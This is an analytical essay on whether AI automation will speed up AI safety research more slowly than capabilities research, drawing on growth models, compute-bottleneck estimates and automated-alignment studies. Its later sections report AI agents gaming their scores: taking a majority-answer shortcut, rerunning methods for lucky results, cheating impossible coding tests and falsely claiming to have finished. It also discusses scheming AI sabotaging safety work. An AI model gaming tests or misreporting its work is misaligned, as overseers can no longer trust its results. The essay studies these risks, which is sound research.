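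Adding up the tally's figures for every year since each organisation's founding gives a stock of about 2,900 researcher-years by the end of 2024. The 620 people working in 2025 would add about 21 percent to that stock in a year. The true percentage is probably higher, because the tally uses each organisation's present staff count for every year since its founding, which overstates staff numbers in the early years.

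On the capabilities side, Eth and Davidson think perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do some kind of AI software research. That would be more than 300 for every technical safety researcher, although the vast majority of these software researchers don't work on the most advanced systems. The number of employees at the leading AI companies roughly doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and his co-authors collected.

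A workforce that has long grown by some percentage a year adds about that percentage to its stock of past work each year. For example, a workforce that doubles every year does 1, 2, 4 and then 8 units of work, so each year's work is about as much as all previous years' work combined. At these growth rates, the leading companies add roughly 100 to 200 percent to their stock each year, compared with roughly 21 percent for safety.

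This reverses the earlier example, in which safety was the field growing faster in proportion to its past. Safety research is young, but most of the work at the leading AI companies is younger still. If AI multiplies both efforts equally for a year, the capabilities stock grows much more in proportion than the safety stock does. The result changes completely, though, with a broader measure of capabilities research:

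| Who counts as doing capabilities research | Added to the stock in a year | Capabilities stock ÷ safety stock, no AI | With m at 10 | With m at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of leading companies, if they double every year | 100% | × 1.7 | × 3.5 | × 4.6 |
| Authors of papers on reinforcement learning | 58% | × 1.3 | × 2.2 | × 2.7 |
| A workforce growing like that of American programmers | 7% | × 0.9 | × 0.5 | × 0.4 |

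(The multipliers are the reference's own arithmetic, with safety adding 21 percent a year. The 58 percent is worked out from Erdil and colleagues' growth rates for 2015 to 2019.)

The first row is probably the most relevant to dangerous systems, since the leading companies are likely to build them first. But those companies rely on decades of other people's published research. If we count that research in their stock, a year of their own work adds a smaller percentage to it, and the result moves towards the bottom of the table.

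Erdil and colleagues warn about the choice between a narrow and a broad count of researchers. In a new field, the narrow count can grow far faster because it starts from a lower base.

### What counts as safety work?

The tally of safety staff has the same problem. It counts people at organisations known for safety work, so it misses university researchers who do safety work without the label, and it appears to leave out many Chinese groups. It also includes one organisation twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another. For the big AI companies, it lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Because it assumes the same number for every year, it can't show whether those teams have grown as fast as the companies around them.

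If safety research inside the companies, like capabilities research, is doubling or tripling every year, it is adding 100 to 200 percent to its own stock each year. Multiplying both efforts equally would then leave the ratio of their stocks unchanged.

Some research could be counted as either safety or capabilities work. Eth and Davidson mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer, as one of the big software advances because it turned text predictors into helpful assistants. It's also a standard alignment method. If all such training counts as safety research, the field has far more than 620 people and has probably grown about as fast as the AI companies.

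These counts matter even if we care only about safety at a given capability level, because the ratio of safety effort to capabilities effort may well be changing. If safety staff grow by 21 percent a year and capabilities staff double every year, the ratio falls by about 40 percent a year and after three years is 22 percent of its starting value. If that fall depends only on the date, an equal surge in both fields helps safety.

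However, companies may be hiring capabilities researchers because better models bring in more revenue and investment. In that case the ratio falls as capabilities rise, and a surge in research makes it fall sooner. The available staff numbers are consistent with both explanations, because capabilities have risen over time.

Better data would help with at least some of this. Cunningham and his co-authors ask AI companies to publish their staff numbers, split by seniority and between researchers and engineers, and their spending on computing power for research. To compare the two fields, companies would also need to split these figures between safety and capabilities, using a common rule for work that belongs to both.

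## What if one field is automated faster or further than the other?

Even if companies kept the ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff constant, AI might multiply one group's work more than the other's. How much this matters depends mainly on whether the difference lasts. If safety research goes on needing more human work than capabilities research does, safety ends up behind by a constant factor or falls ever further behind. If AI merely learns to do capabilities research first, safety's loss is large at the start and negligible later. Computing power may also hold back one field more than the other, and here safety could be the one that gains. (The worked figures here and below come from no source unless one is named.)

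### Work that only people can do

Suppose a piece of capabilities research takes people 100 days, and AI can do 95 days' worth of it 100 times as fast. The AI's part then takes 0.95 days and people need five days for the rest, so the whole job takes 5.95 days, a speed-up of about 17. If AI can do only 80 days' worth of a similar piece of safety research, people need 20 days for the rest, and the job takes 20.8 days, a speed-up of about 5. Even an AI that worked instantly couldn't raise these speed-ups above 20 and 5.

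This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies to scientific progress. If AI does a fraction f of the work v times as fast, the speed-up is

1 / (1 − f + f/v).

Anthropic's engineers merge far more code than they used to, and human code review has already become a new bottleneck.

Once people are the bottleneck, a faster AI hardly helps. If AI did its 80 percent of safety research 1,000 times as fast instead of 100 times, the overall speed-up would rise only from 4.8 to 5.0. If it instead did 90 percent of the work at 100 times the speed, the overall speed-up would rise to 9.2. A company that wants safety research to keep up should therefore look for more tasks that AI can take over rather than for a faster AI.

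In the two-field equation, unequal speed-ups act like a change in the effort ratio σ. Suppose λ and both difficulty exponents are 1, both fields start at level 1, and σ is 0.1. If automation speeds up capabilities research by a factor of 17 and safety research by a factor of 5, the effective σ falls to 0.029. When capabilities reach 100, safety is then at 3.8, compared with 10.9 under equal speed-ups. When capabilities reach 10,000, safety is at 287 instead of 1,001. The shortfall levels off at a factor of 3.5, so on a logarithmic scale safety falls behind by a fixed amount and then grows at the same rate as it would have under equal speed-ups.

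It loses much more if people's share of capabilities research keeps shrinking while their share of safety research doesn't. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose AI's part of the work takes no time at all:

| People's share of the work | Safety when capabilities reach 100 | Safety when capabilities reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The same in both fields | 10.9 | 1,001 |
| 5% in capabilities and 20% in safety, constant | 3.5 | 251 |
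| 5% and 20% at first, both halving whenever capabilities quadruple | 3.5 | 251 |
| 5% in capabilities at first, halving whenever capabilities quadruple; 20% in safety, constant | 1.5 | 6.0 |

In the last row, safety is behind by a factor of about 7.5 at the lower capability level and 170 at the higher one, and the factor keeps growing. In the long run, the gap depends on how fast people's share shrinks in each field. The starting shares, which most people argue about, change it only by a constant factor.

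Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share of research work shrinks as METR's time horizon grows. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with 50 percent reliability. In his baseline, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. A human share of 5 percent would fall to 2 percent after one doubling and 0.8 percent after two.

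The 60 percent figure comes from how work is spread across short and long tasks. If more of a field's work is in very long tasks, each doubling lets AI take over a smaller share of the remaining work. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range for this spread, that share is only about 30 percent. His range expresses uncertainty about a single set of software and research tasks, not a difference between fields, but it gives an idea of how much such a difference could matter. If capabilities research started at a human share of 5 percent and followed his baseline, while safety research started at 20 percent and followed the bottom of his range, five doublings would bring the shares to about 0.05 and 3.3 percent. The ratio between the fields' maximum speeds would rise from 4 to 62. Five doublings take less than two years at the 131-day doubling time he uses.

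Amdahl's law may also be too strict, because it lets no amount of AI work make up for missing human work. Tadepalli allows for some replacement. His elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can stand in for another, is 0.61, where 0 would give Amdahl's law. Putting the two fields into his formula gives these speed-ups:

| | Capabilities (AI can do 95%) | Safety (AI can do 80%) | Ratio |
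|---|---|---|---|
| No substitution, unlimited AI labour | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Some substitution, AI labour worth 100 times the human labour | 91 | 33 | 2.8 |
| Some substitution, unlimited AI labour | 2,170 | 62 | 35 |

A softer bottleneck speeds up both fields. It narrows the gap between them while AI labour is still limited, but with enough AI labour it makes the gap much wider than it would be under Amdahl's law. People who expect human bottlenecks to be mild therefore have more reason to worry about a lasting gap, at least once AI labour is abundant.

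Safety research may stay less automated than capabilities research because nobody wants people to leave it. In Anthropic's picture of fully automated AI development, people would probably move most of their effort to overseeing and checking what the AI systems do. Handing that oversight to the systems would defeat at least part of its purpose.

On the other hand, people no longer needed for capabilities research could move to safety research. In the earlier example of 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, suppose AI came to do all the capabilities research and the 1,000 moved to safety. If they were as good at it as the 100 already there, the human part of safety research would go 11 times as fast, which would raise the limit on safety's speed from 5 times to 55 times its old level. Even before capabilities research was fully automated, if AI had made it 17 times as fast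 and safety research 5 times as fast, a company could restore the fields' original relative speed by moving about 185 of its 1,000 capabilities researchers to safety. That would be a big reorganisation, but it's an ordinary management decision and needs no new technology.

### A head start for capabilities

Now suppose that AI will eventually multiply both fields' work equally but can do capabilities research first. σ is still 0.1, and λ and both difficulty exponents are still 1. Before AI contributes anything to safety, capabilities rise from 1 to 100, too quickly for human safety researchers to achieve much. AI then starts doing safety research too, which gets the usual tenth of the labour.

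| Capabilities | Safety, no head start | Safety, after the head start | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.9 | 1 | 91% |
| 200 | 20.9 | 11 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 100.9 | 91 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1,000.9 | 991 | 1% |

Safety research never makes up the 9.9 points it missed, but the shortfall stops mattering because later capability levels take much more research, all of which comes with a tenth as much safety research.

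The speed at which the loss fades therefore depends on how much harder capabilities research gets. With β_c at 1, going from 1 to 100 takes 1 percent of the research needed to reach 10,000. With β_c at 0.5 it takes 9 percent, and at 0.25 it takes 24 percent. If λ is 1, these last two values correspond to r values of 2 and 4, both within the range of Eth and Davidson's best guess before they allow for a fixed supply of chips. So the head start could matter for longer than the table implies if returns to capabilities research are very good.

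The calculation is not reassuring if the danger comes early. Suppose again that a system needs safety equal to 5 percent of its capability level. Safety would always meet that requirement if neither field had a head start, but when capabilities research is automated first, safety falls short from capability level 20 until level 180, even though AI starts doing safety research at level 100.

The length of this unsafe stretch depends on the feedback loop. If research labour grows in proportion to capabilities, and capabilities initially rise by 1 point a year, the stretch lasts 2.2 years. If labour grows in proportion to capabilities to the power 1.5, it lasts less than four months. For comparison, the scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* lasts 18 months at full speed, so a six-month head start would cover a third of it.

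A pause in capabilities research could close the gap, because safety research can continue during it. Suppose the company pauses at level 100, as soon as AI can do safety research, and its labour has grown in proportion to capabilities. The existing safety labour would take just under five months to raise safety from 1 to 5. If the company also moved all of its capabilities labour to safety, it would take 13 days. This assumes that AI capabilities researchers make good safety researchers and that the company knows how far behind safety is, and the second assumption seems much less likely to hold. But a short pause at the right moment would help far more than the same pause later, when safety has nearly caught up. The pause also wouldn't undo whatever happened between levels 20 and 100.

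The head start might run out by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up only some parts of building a model. If a training run has two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free, the run still costs half of what it did, so efficiency doubles and then stalls until AI can improve the other step. Some steps are also close to a limit. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already uses 50 percent of their computing power, further research can at most double the code's speed.

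The same paper separates the "narrow" capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter in the rest of the economy. An AI could race ahead at optimising code while improving much more slowly at practical tasks that are harder to check. If the danger comes from broad capabilities, a head start in narrow ones would do less harm than the table implies. (If it comes from hacking, which also mostly involves code, it might do just as much.)

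Safety could have the head start instead. Suppose AI multiplies safety research by 100 and doesn't speed up capabilities research at all while capabilities go from 1 to 2. Safety is then at 11 instead of 1.1. This lead also fades to 1 percent by capability level 10,000, but it's very useful before then. Even if all safety research stopped when capabilities reached 2, safety would meet the 5 percent requirement up to capability level 220.

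### Different needs for computing power

If the supply of chips stays the same, a field that depends heavily on experiments will gain less from a surge in AI labour.

Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

speed = [w × K^q + (1 − w) × L^q]^(1/q).

K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and both are 1 before the surge. The weight w measures how much the field depends on computing power, and the exponent q, which economists usually write as ρ, measures how well labour can replace computing power. If q is negative, labour and computing power are complements. L^q then shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the speed approaches a ceiling of w^(1/q). If q is 0 or more, there is no ceiling.

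Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the ceiling for capabilities research with w set to one half. If q is −0.2, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32, so even unlimited numbers of superhuman AI researchers could speed up progress by a factor of at most 32. Economists' estimates of q from other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, giving ceilings between about 2 and 100. A study of American manufacturing implies a q of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6.

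Forethought thinks a q between −0.2 and 0 is most likely for AI research, for several reasons:

- The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and a surge in AI labour would change it by several orders of magnitude.
- They count extra workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher in a company were as good as its best one.
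- More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, but the number of those that the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, and Forethought sees no sign that algorithmic progress slowed down.
- Researchers can choose whichever route to better AI needs the least computing power.

These arguments are about capabilities research, and the one about efficient algorithms may not apply to safety research. A capabilities researcher can often try an idea on a small model, but a safety researcher who wants to know whether the newest model behaves well has to test that model, and new models keep getting bigger.

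Still, safety research as a whole may well need less computing power, as Wehner's rough ratings suggest. If safety's weight is 0.2 instead of 0.5 and q is −0.2 in both fields, its ceiling is 5⁵, or about 3,000, nearly a hundred times as high. The difference takes a long time to appear in full:

| Research labour | Speed if w is 0.5 | Speed if w is 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 10 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
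| × 100 | 6.0 | 27 | 4.5 |
| × 1,000 | 10 | 97 | 9 |
| × 1,000,000 | 24 | 1,014 | 43 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 3,125 | 98 |

A hundredfold increase in labour would therefore give safety research an advantage of 4.5, slightly more than the 3.5 it lost in the example of 95 and 80 percent automation. The two effects could roughly cancel, but only if both sets of invented numbers were right.

Forethought says that choosing q between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That may be good enough for its own question, whether progress can keep accelerating, but it is less adequate for comparing two fields. With w at one half and a thousand times the labour, research goes 32 times as fast if q is 0 and 10 times as fast if q is −0.2. This threefold difference is about as large as the others considered here.

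Companies could estimate w from their accounts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that if a company spends its research budget sensibly, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1 percent. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training models. If the rest counts as computing power, w is two thirds for capabilities research, and with q at −0.2 the ceiling is only about 8. A company could quickly do the same calculation for its safety teams.

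Estimating q is much harder. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to do so in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research budgets rose. A falling share would have suggested that they needed computing power and researchers in fairly fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution at 2.58. Any value above 1 corresponds to a positive q, so computing power would set no ceiling.

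A further estimate counts experiments instead of raw computing power. Experiments close to the size of the newest models have become more expensive because the models have grown so fast, yet companies kept buying them, as if there were no substitute. This lowers the estimated elasticity to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0. At 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

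So the same data suggest either that computing power is no bottleneck or that it is an absolute one. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two results. The first rests on better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely.

The data are thin, with 27 yearly observations from four companies, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for the computing power used in research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what each company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 percent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing power for research and development that year went to final training runs, which would make the rest nine times as large as the training runs instead of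 a third as large. Part of the discrepancy may come from what each source counts as training. A wrong ratio would bias the estimates only if the true ratio changed over the decade, in which case the second estimate, which depends on the number of experiments, could be badly wrong.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote a year later, calls these findings inconclusive. It proposes that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and measure what they achieve, possibly using AI labour instead of people to save money. Including some safety teams would provide the first real evidence on whether safety research needs less computing power. If near-frontier experiments were essential for capabilities research but not for most safety research, a surge in AI labour would favour safety by more than any number in the table.

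### When the mismatch would be worst

In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt describes these differences in terms of a "safety tax", which is the total safety investment a dangerous technology needs at a given capability level, divided by the total investment in capabilities. Some safety problems have solutions that are cheap once found, such as fire-resistant materials for buildings. Others, such as computer security, need continuing work as the technology changes. He generally expects the tax to start low, because a weak technology can't do much harm, then rise to a peak and fall to a steady level once the research is done. Keeping a technology safe should be fairly easy if the tax never exceeds 0.1 percent, but would take very serious coordination if it ever reached 1,000 times the spending on capabilities.

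Automation changes the safety tax, meaning the money and staff companies devote to safety relative to capabilities, because it changes how much work those resources produce. Suppose a capability level needs a tenth as much safety work as capabilities work. If automation raises each researcher's output 17-fold in capabilities and 5-fold in safety, the tax on new work rises from 10 percent to 34 percent. If the speed-ups are reversed, the tax falls to about 3 percent.

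For AI, Cotton-Barratt expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat but not overwhelmingly better than people. Some of his reasons are unrelated to automation. A system about as clever as a person would struggle to build an independent power base or run its own leading AI laboratory, and companies would be watching for one that tried to steer their research from inside. By the time systems are strongly superintelligent, somewhat weaker ones will probably have worked out much of the general theory of how to align and supervise them. A completely new kind of AI could make that knowledge obsolete, though he expects some of the practices to survive.

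Cotton-Barratt's other reasons concern the mismatch between the fields. Before systems are mildly superintelligent, people set the pace at which AI takes over new kinds of work, so no field can get far ahead. Strongly superintelligent systems could do any research well, so each field's speed would depend on how people divided computing power and how quickly the field's returns diminished. In between, AI may be superhuman in some fields of research and still poor in others. He admits that this argument is symmetric, since AI could equally be far better at safety research than at capabilities research.

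He therefore adds two reasons to expect capabilities research to be automated first. Good metrics are easier to design for capabilities research, and AI can learn faster where it has them. Safety research may also require philosophical competence that capabilities research doesn't, in order to recognise which directions are safer. He suspects that both disadvantages will disappear with stronger AI, which could use its own judgement where there is no good metric, or design better metrics. But he isn't very confident about any of this, and the second disadvantage could easily last longer than he expects, because if companies train AI mainly on problems whose answers they can check, philosophy will be one of the last things it gets good at.

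If Cotton-Barratt is right, people will do a larger share of safety research than of capabilities research only temporarily, so capabilities research gets a head start rather than a lasting advantage. That is better in the long run, but on his account safety research would catch up only after AI systems had passed the capability levels where it mattered most.

Even if either field is equally likely to be automated faster, unequal automation adds risk when equal automation would have been enough. Suppose a system at capability level 100 needs safety of 5, and equal automation would produce 10.9. If one field instead gets 3.5 times the other's speed-up, safety reaches 36 when safety research is faster and 3.8 when capabilities research is. The surplus in the first case doesn't make up for the shortfall in the second, so the chance of an unsafe system rises from zero to one half. If the system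 needed safety of 20, equal automation would be sure to fail, and unequal automation would have an even chance of success.

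## Which field is AI automating faster?

Jan Wehner forecasts that AI will make most areas of capabilities research ten times as fast before it does the same for most areas of safety research. Ten times as fast means making ten years' progress in one year. He predicts the order but not the dates, and thinks the order would be the same for any speed-up between twofold and thirtyfold. He is probably right, but the forecast took him about a week, his scores give capabilities research only a small lead, and at least one company's figures are weak evidence for the opposite.

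### Ten areas and seven factors

The need for computing power is only one of seven factors on which Wehner scored his ten areas of research, five in each field. Higher scores, up to 10, go to work that AI should speed up sooner. The table averages his scores over each field's five areas, and its last column shows how much each factor adds to the lead of capabilities research. (The field averages for each factor and the last column are the reference's own arithmetic, as are the worked figures below unless a source is named.)

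| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Adds to capabilities' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 1.18 |
| Little need for computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 0.01 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 0.30 |
| Low risk from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 0.34 |
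| Data for AI to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.08 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 | 1.24 |

(A scheming AI pursues a hidden goal while pretending to cooperate, so it might do safety research badly on purpose.)

Feedback contributes most to the lead Wehner gives capabilities research. A capabilities researcher can usually tell from a test score whether a change worked, while a safety researcher often can't. But safety research needs less computing power, which offsets nearly all of this advantage. Most of the remaining lead comes from engineering, incentives and scheming. The lead would disappear if Wehner raised the weight on computing power from 2.5 to 5.4, and he says he is quite uncertain about the weights.

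Four of the five capabilities areas score higher than every safety area. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, scores highest at 7.35. The fifth area, better algorithms for pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text), scores only 5.37 because its experiments need so much computing power. Three safety areas score higher than that: testing models for dangerous capabilities (5.93), containing AI systems that might be untrustworthy (5.78) and working out what happens inside a model (5.53). Alignment theory scores lowest at 4.04.

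An average can mislead if a field needs all of its parts. If nobody can make a powerful system safe without better alignment theory, then safety can advance only as fast as the theory does, however fast the testing gets. Likewise, if most progress in capabilities comes from pre-training, the high score for scaffolding matters less.

One commenter objected to the scheming factor because there is a significant chance that AI systems won't scheme, and thought a forecast should allow for both possibilities. Wehner had already halved the factor's weight because of this uncertainty. Removing the factor shrinks capabilities research's lead from 1.24 to 0.94, and restoring its full weight raises the lead to 1.51, so capabilities research stays ahead in both cases. But a weighted average may be the wrong tool for this risk. If AI systems sabotaged safety research and nobody noticed, more AI labour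 could set the field back, whatever its score on the other factors.

The same commenter raised the problem that more capable models take longer to test, and expects much safety research to keep using short tests. The commenter later decided that this point was about feedback, not task length. The lead would disappear only if the feedback score of capabilities research fell from 7.5 to about 3.2, slightly below that of safety research. That seems unlikely as long as work on efficiency and pre-training can still be tested quickly.

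### Research that is hard to grade

Carlsmith also thinks that how easily AI can automate research depends mainly on feedback. He thinks "number-go-up" research, where a metric shows whether the work succeeded, will be easiest to automate. Ordinary experimental science is harder, because the results need interpreting. Conceptual research is hardest, because people can do little to evaluate it except think about it.

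*Automated alignment is harder than you think* develops this into an argument against relying on automated safety research. It calls a task crisp if experts can verify success, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, and fuzzy if there are no clear criteria for success. People can easily judge some fuzzy tasks, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The problem is fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, because they train AI systems to repeat their mistakes and don't notice when the systems do so.

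Alignment research has more of these tasks because researchers have to rely on substitutes for what they care about, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system they are worried about.

They also have to combine the evidence. Suppose the odds that a new model is scheming start out even, and ten papers each halve them. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the probability is about 5 percent. Papers by copies of the same AI system are especially likely to share such a weakness, because the copies have the same training.

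In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and then Einstein's special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Safety researchers may not get the chance to correct their errors, because the first sign of one could be a dangerous AI that a company has already released.

If this argument is right, companies will overestimate how far they have automated safety research. The automation multiplier counts quality-adjusted work, so a thousand papers with hidden errors add much less than a thousand good ones. There is already reason to distrust current models' work. When developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples.

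However, the argument is strongest for the final judgement that a powerful system is safe, which is a small part of the work. The same paper predicts that AI agents will do much of the earlier work, including building test environments and monitoring models for misbehaviour, while people set the direction and weigh the evidence. (The agents' work also involves judgement, since an agent that attacks a model to find its weaknesses has to decide which behaviours to look for and what counts as a failure.) Human judgement could therefore hold back safety research even if AI did nearly everything else.

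### Nine copies of Claude

Two studies by Anthropic test how much safety research AI can do when it has a score to aim at. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) is about the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. Researchers train a strong model on the answers of a much weaker one and measure how much of its potential the strong model still reaches. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. The score is 0 if the strong model does only as well as the weak one and 1 if it reaches its full potential.

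Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving on four promising methods from earlier research and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, each with its own workspace, a way to get its ideas scored and a forum for sharing results with the others. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

The AI researchers gained less per hour than the two people did, but their labour was cheaper. If the people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours and gained about 0.21 points per hundred hours, compared with 0.09 for the AI, though the later points may have been harder to gain. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its later study, the people's time would have cost about $17,000. The AI researchers gained more than three times as much for nearly the same money.

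Few data exist for safety research, and these figures can't settle whether r is above or below 1, because the estimate depends on how progress is measured. Total hours rose about eightfold, from 112 to 912. If progress means the score itself, it rose 4.2-fold, which gives an r of about 0.7. If it means reducing the remaining gap, the gap shrank 26-fold, which gives an r of about 1.5. Both estimates leave out the earlier research that both teams built on. The score also can't go above 1, so the same problem can't be used to measure how much another 800 hours would add.

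The study suggests that running copies of a researcher in parallel adds little if they all have the same idea. Anthropic gave each of the nine copies a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these hints, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people. Telling the copies exactly what steps to follow also hurt their progress badly, because when left alone they tested ideas in small experiments before running bigger ones.

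The results only partly carried over to other problems. The best method, which the copies had developed on chat tasks, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company thinks this may be because the trial was an early one that tested a single method and used a simple way of scoring.

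### Ten failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen et al., August 2026) studies AI agents that repair known safety failures. A later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. For each of ten failures, including deception, power seeking and giving in to harmful requests, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained a small open model. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

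Scores rose steadily on all ten failures. Each winning method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not optimized for, and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research had up to eight hours to propose a method, and they produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours of searching to do so.

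This doesn't show that the agents' ideas were individually better. The agents scored about 150 methods for each failure, while the people proposed about four. Even if all the ideas had come from the same pool, the best would have been one of the agents' about 97 percent of the time, and the agents would have had about an 82 percent chance of winning on all seven failures. The people also couldn't test and improve their ideas. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, and that picking the best of so many noisy scores exaggerates the agents' result.

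For automation, though, quantity may be what matters. An agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the chips it trains on, so the five agents' 6.4 hours of work cost up to about $130. Eight hours of one person's work cost $1,200. Anthropic suggests that cheap experiments could partly make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas will work. The bottleneck would then move from having ideas to evaluating them.

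Human guidance also made little difference. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human idea to start from, and these did about as well as 30 runs that chose their own direction. But people had already chosen the failures and the tests, and Africa considers that step, turning a worry into something testable, to be the bottleneck.

Sharing results seems to have helped more. When the agents working on sycophancy couldn't read each other's results, the share of headroom they closed fell from 23 to 17 percent. Without the survey of earlier research, it fell from 29 to 21 percent. Each comparison has only one run per condition, so the differences could be luck. If they are real, they suggest that adding agents helps this kind of safety research as long as the agents can build on each other's work.

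The experiment most relevant to the future used a weaker model to improve the alignment of a stronger one, which is roughly what companies will need if each generation of AI is to help align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, close to the released version's 72 percent.

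### What a score leaves out

All these results depend on tests that already exist. If a failure first appears in a more powerful model, or was too rare in earlier models for anyone to build a test, the agents have no score to improve. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because it has a single objective measure of success, and warns that most alignment problems are far less clear-cut.

Even a good test can miss damage to a model's capabilities. In the August study, all ten winning methods made their models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. All ten still passed the capability check, which detects only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

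Some of the agents also cheated. In April, one noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer every time. In August, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had rerun the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the winning methods came from cheating, but the agents that cheated weren't trying very hard to hide it.

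Slow feedback is another problem. An agent that needs half an hour to train a model can run at most 96 trials in 48 hours, but the agent can run only one if a failure takes two days of the model's work to appear. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that automated alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Wehner's forecast rests largely on the same difference.

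Researchers could narrow the gap between the two fields by finding ways to score work on more safety problems. Wehner suggests building models with planted faults for others to find, and running simulated contests between an AI that tries to cause harm and a team that tries to stop it. Anthropic hopes better weak-to-strong methods would help train AI systems to judge work that is hard to score. But if agents optimise for a flawed score, the flaw affects all the research that relies on that score.

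Neither study compares the two fields. The agents would probably also do well on capabilities problems with clear scores, which are more common than safety problems with clear scores. The closest capabilities experiment is the one mentioned earlier, in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model and found hardly any improvements after the first few thousand dollars. Anthropic's agents spent $18,000 on their safety problem and almost reached the maximum score. This comparison favours safety research, but it covers only one problem from each field, and the safety problem may just have been easier.

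### What the companies report

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI does, how well people and software oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

The best-known figure, from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, is that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the task while a person supervised, which is AL4 on Epoch AI's scale. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work.

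According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks collected from its work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude judged how automated they were. Anthropic is therefore rating itself, and using Claude to rate Claude's own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods.

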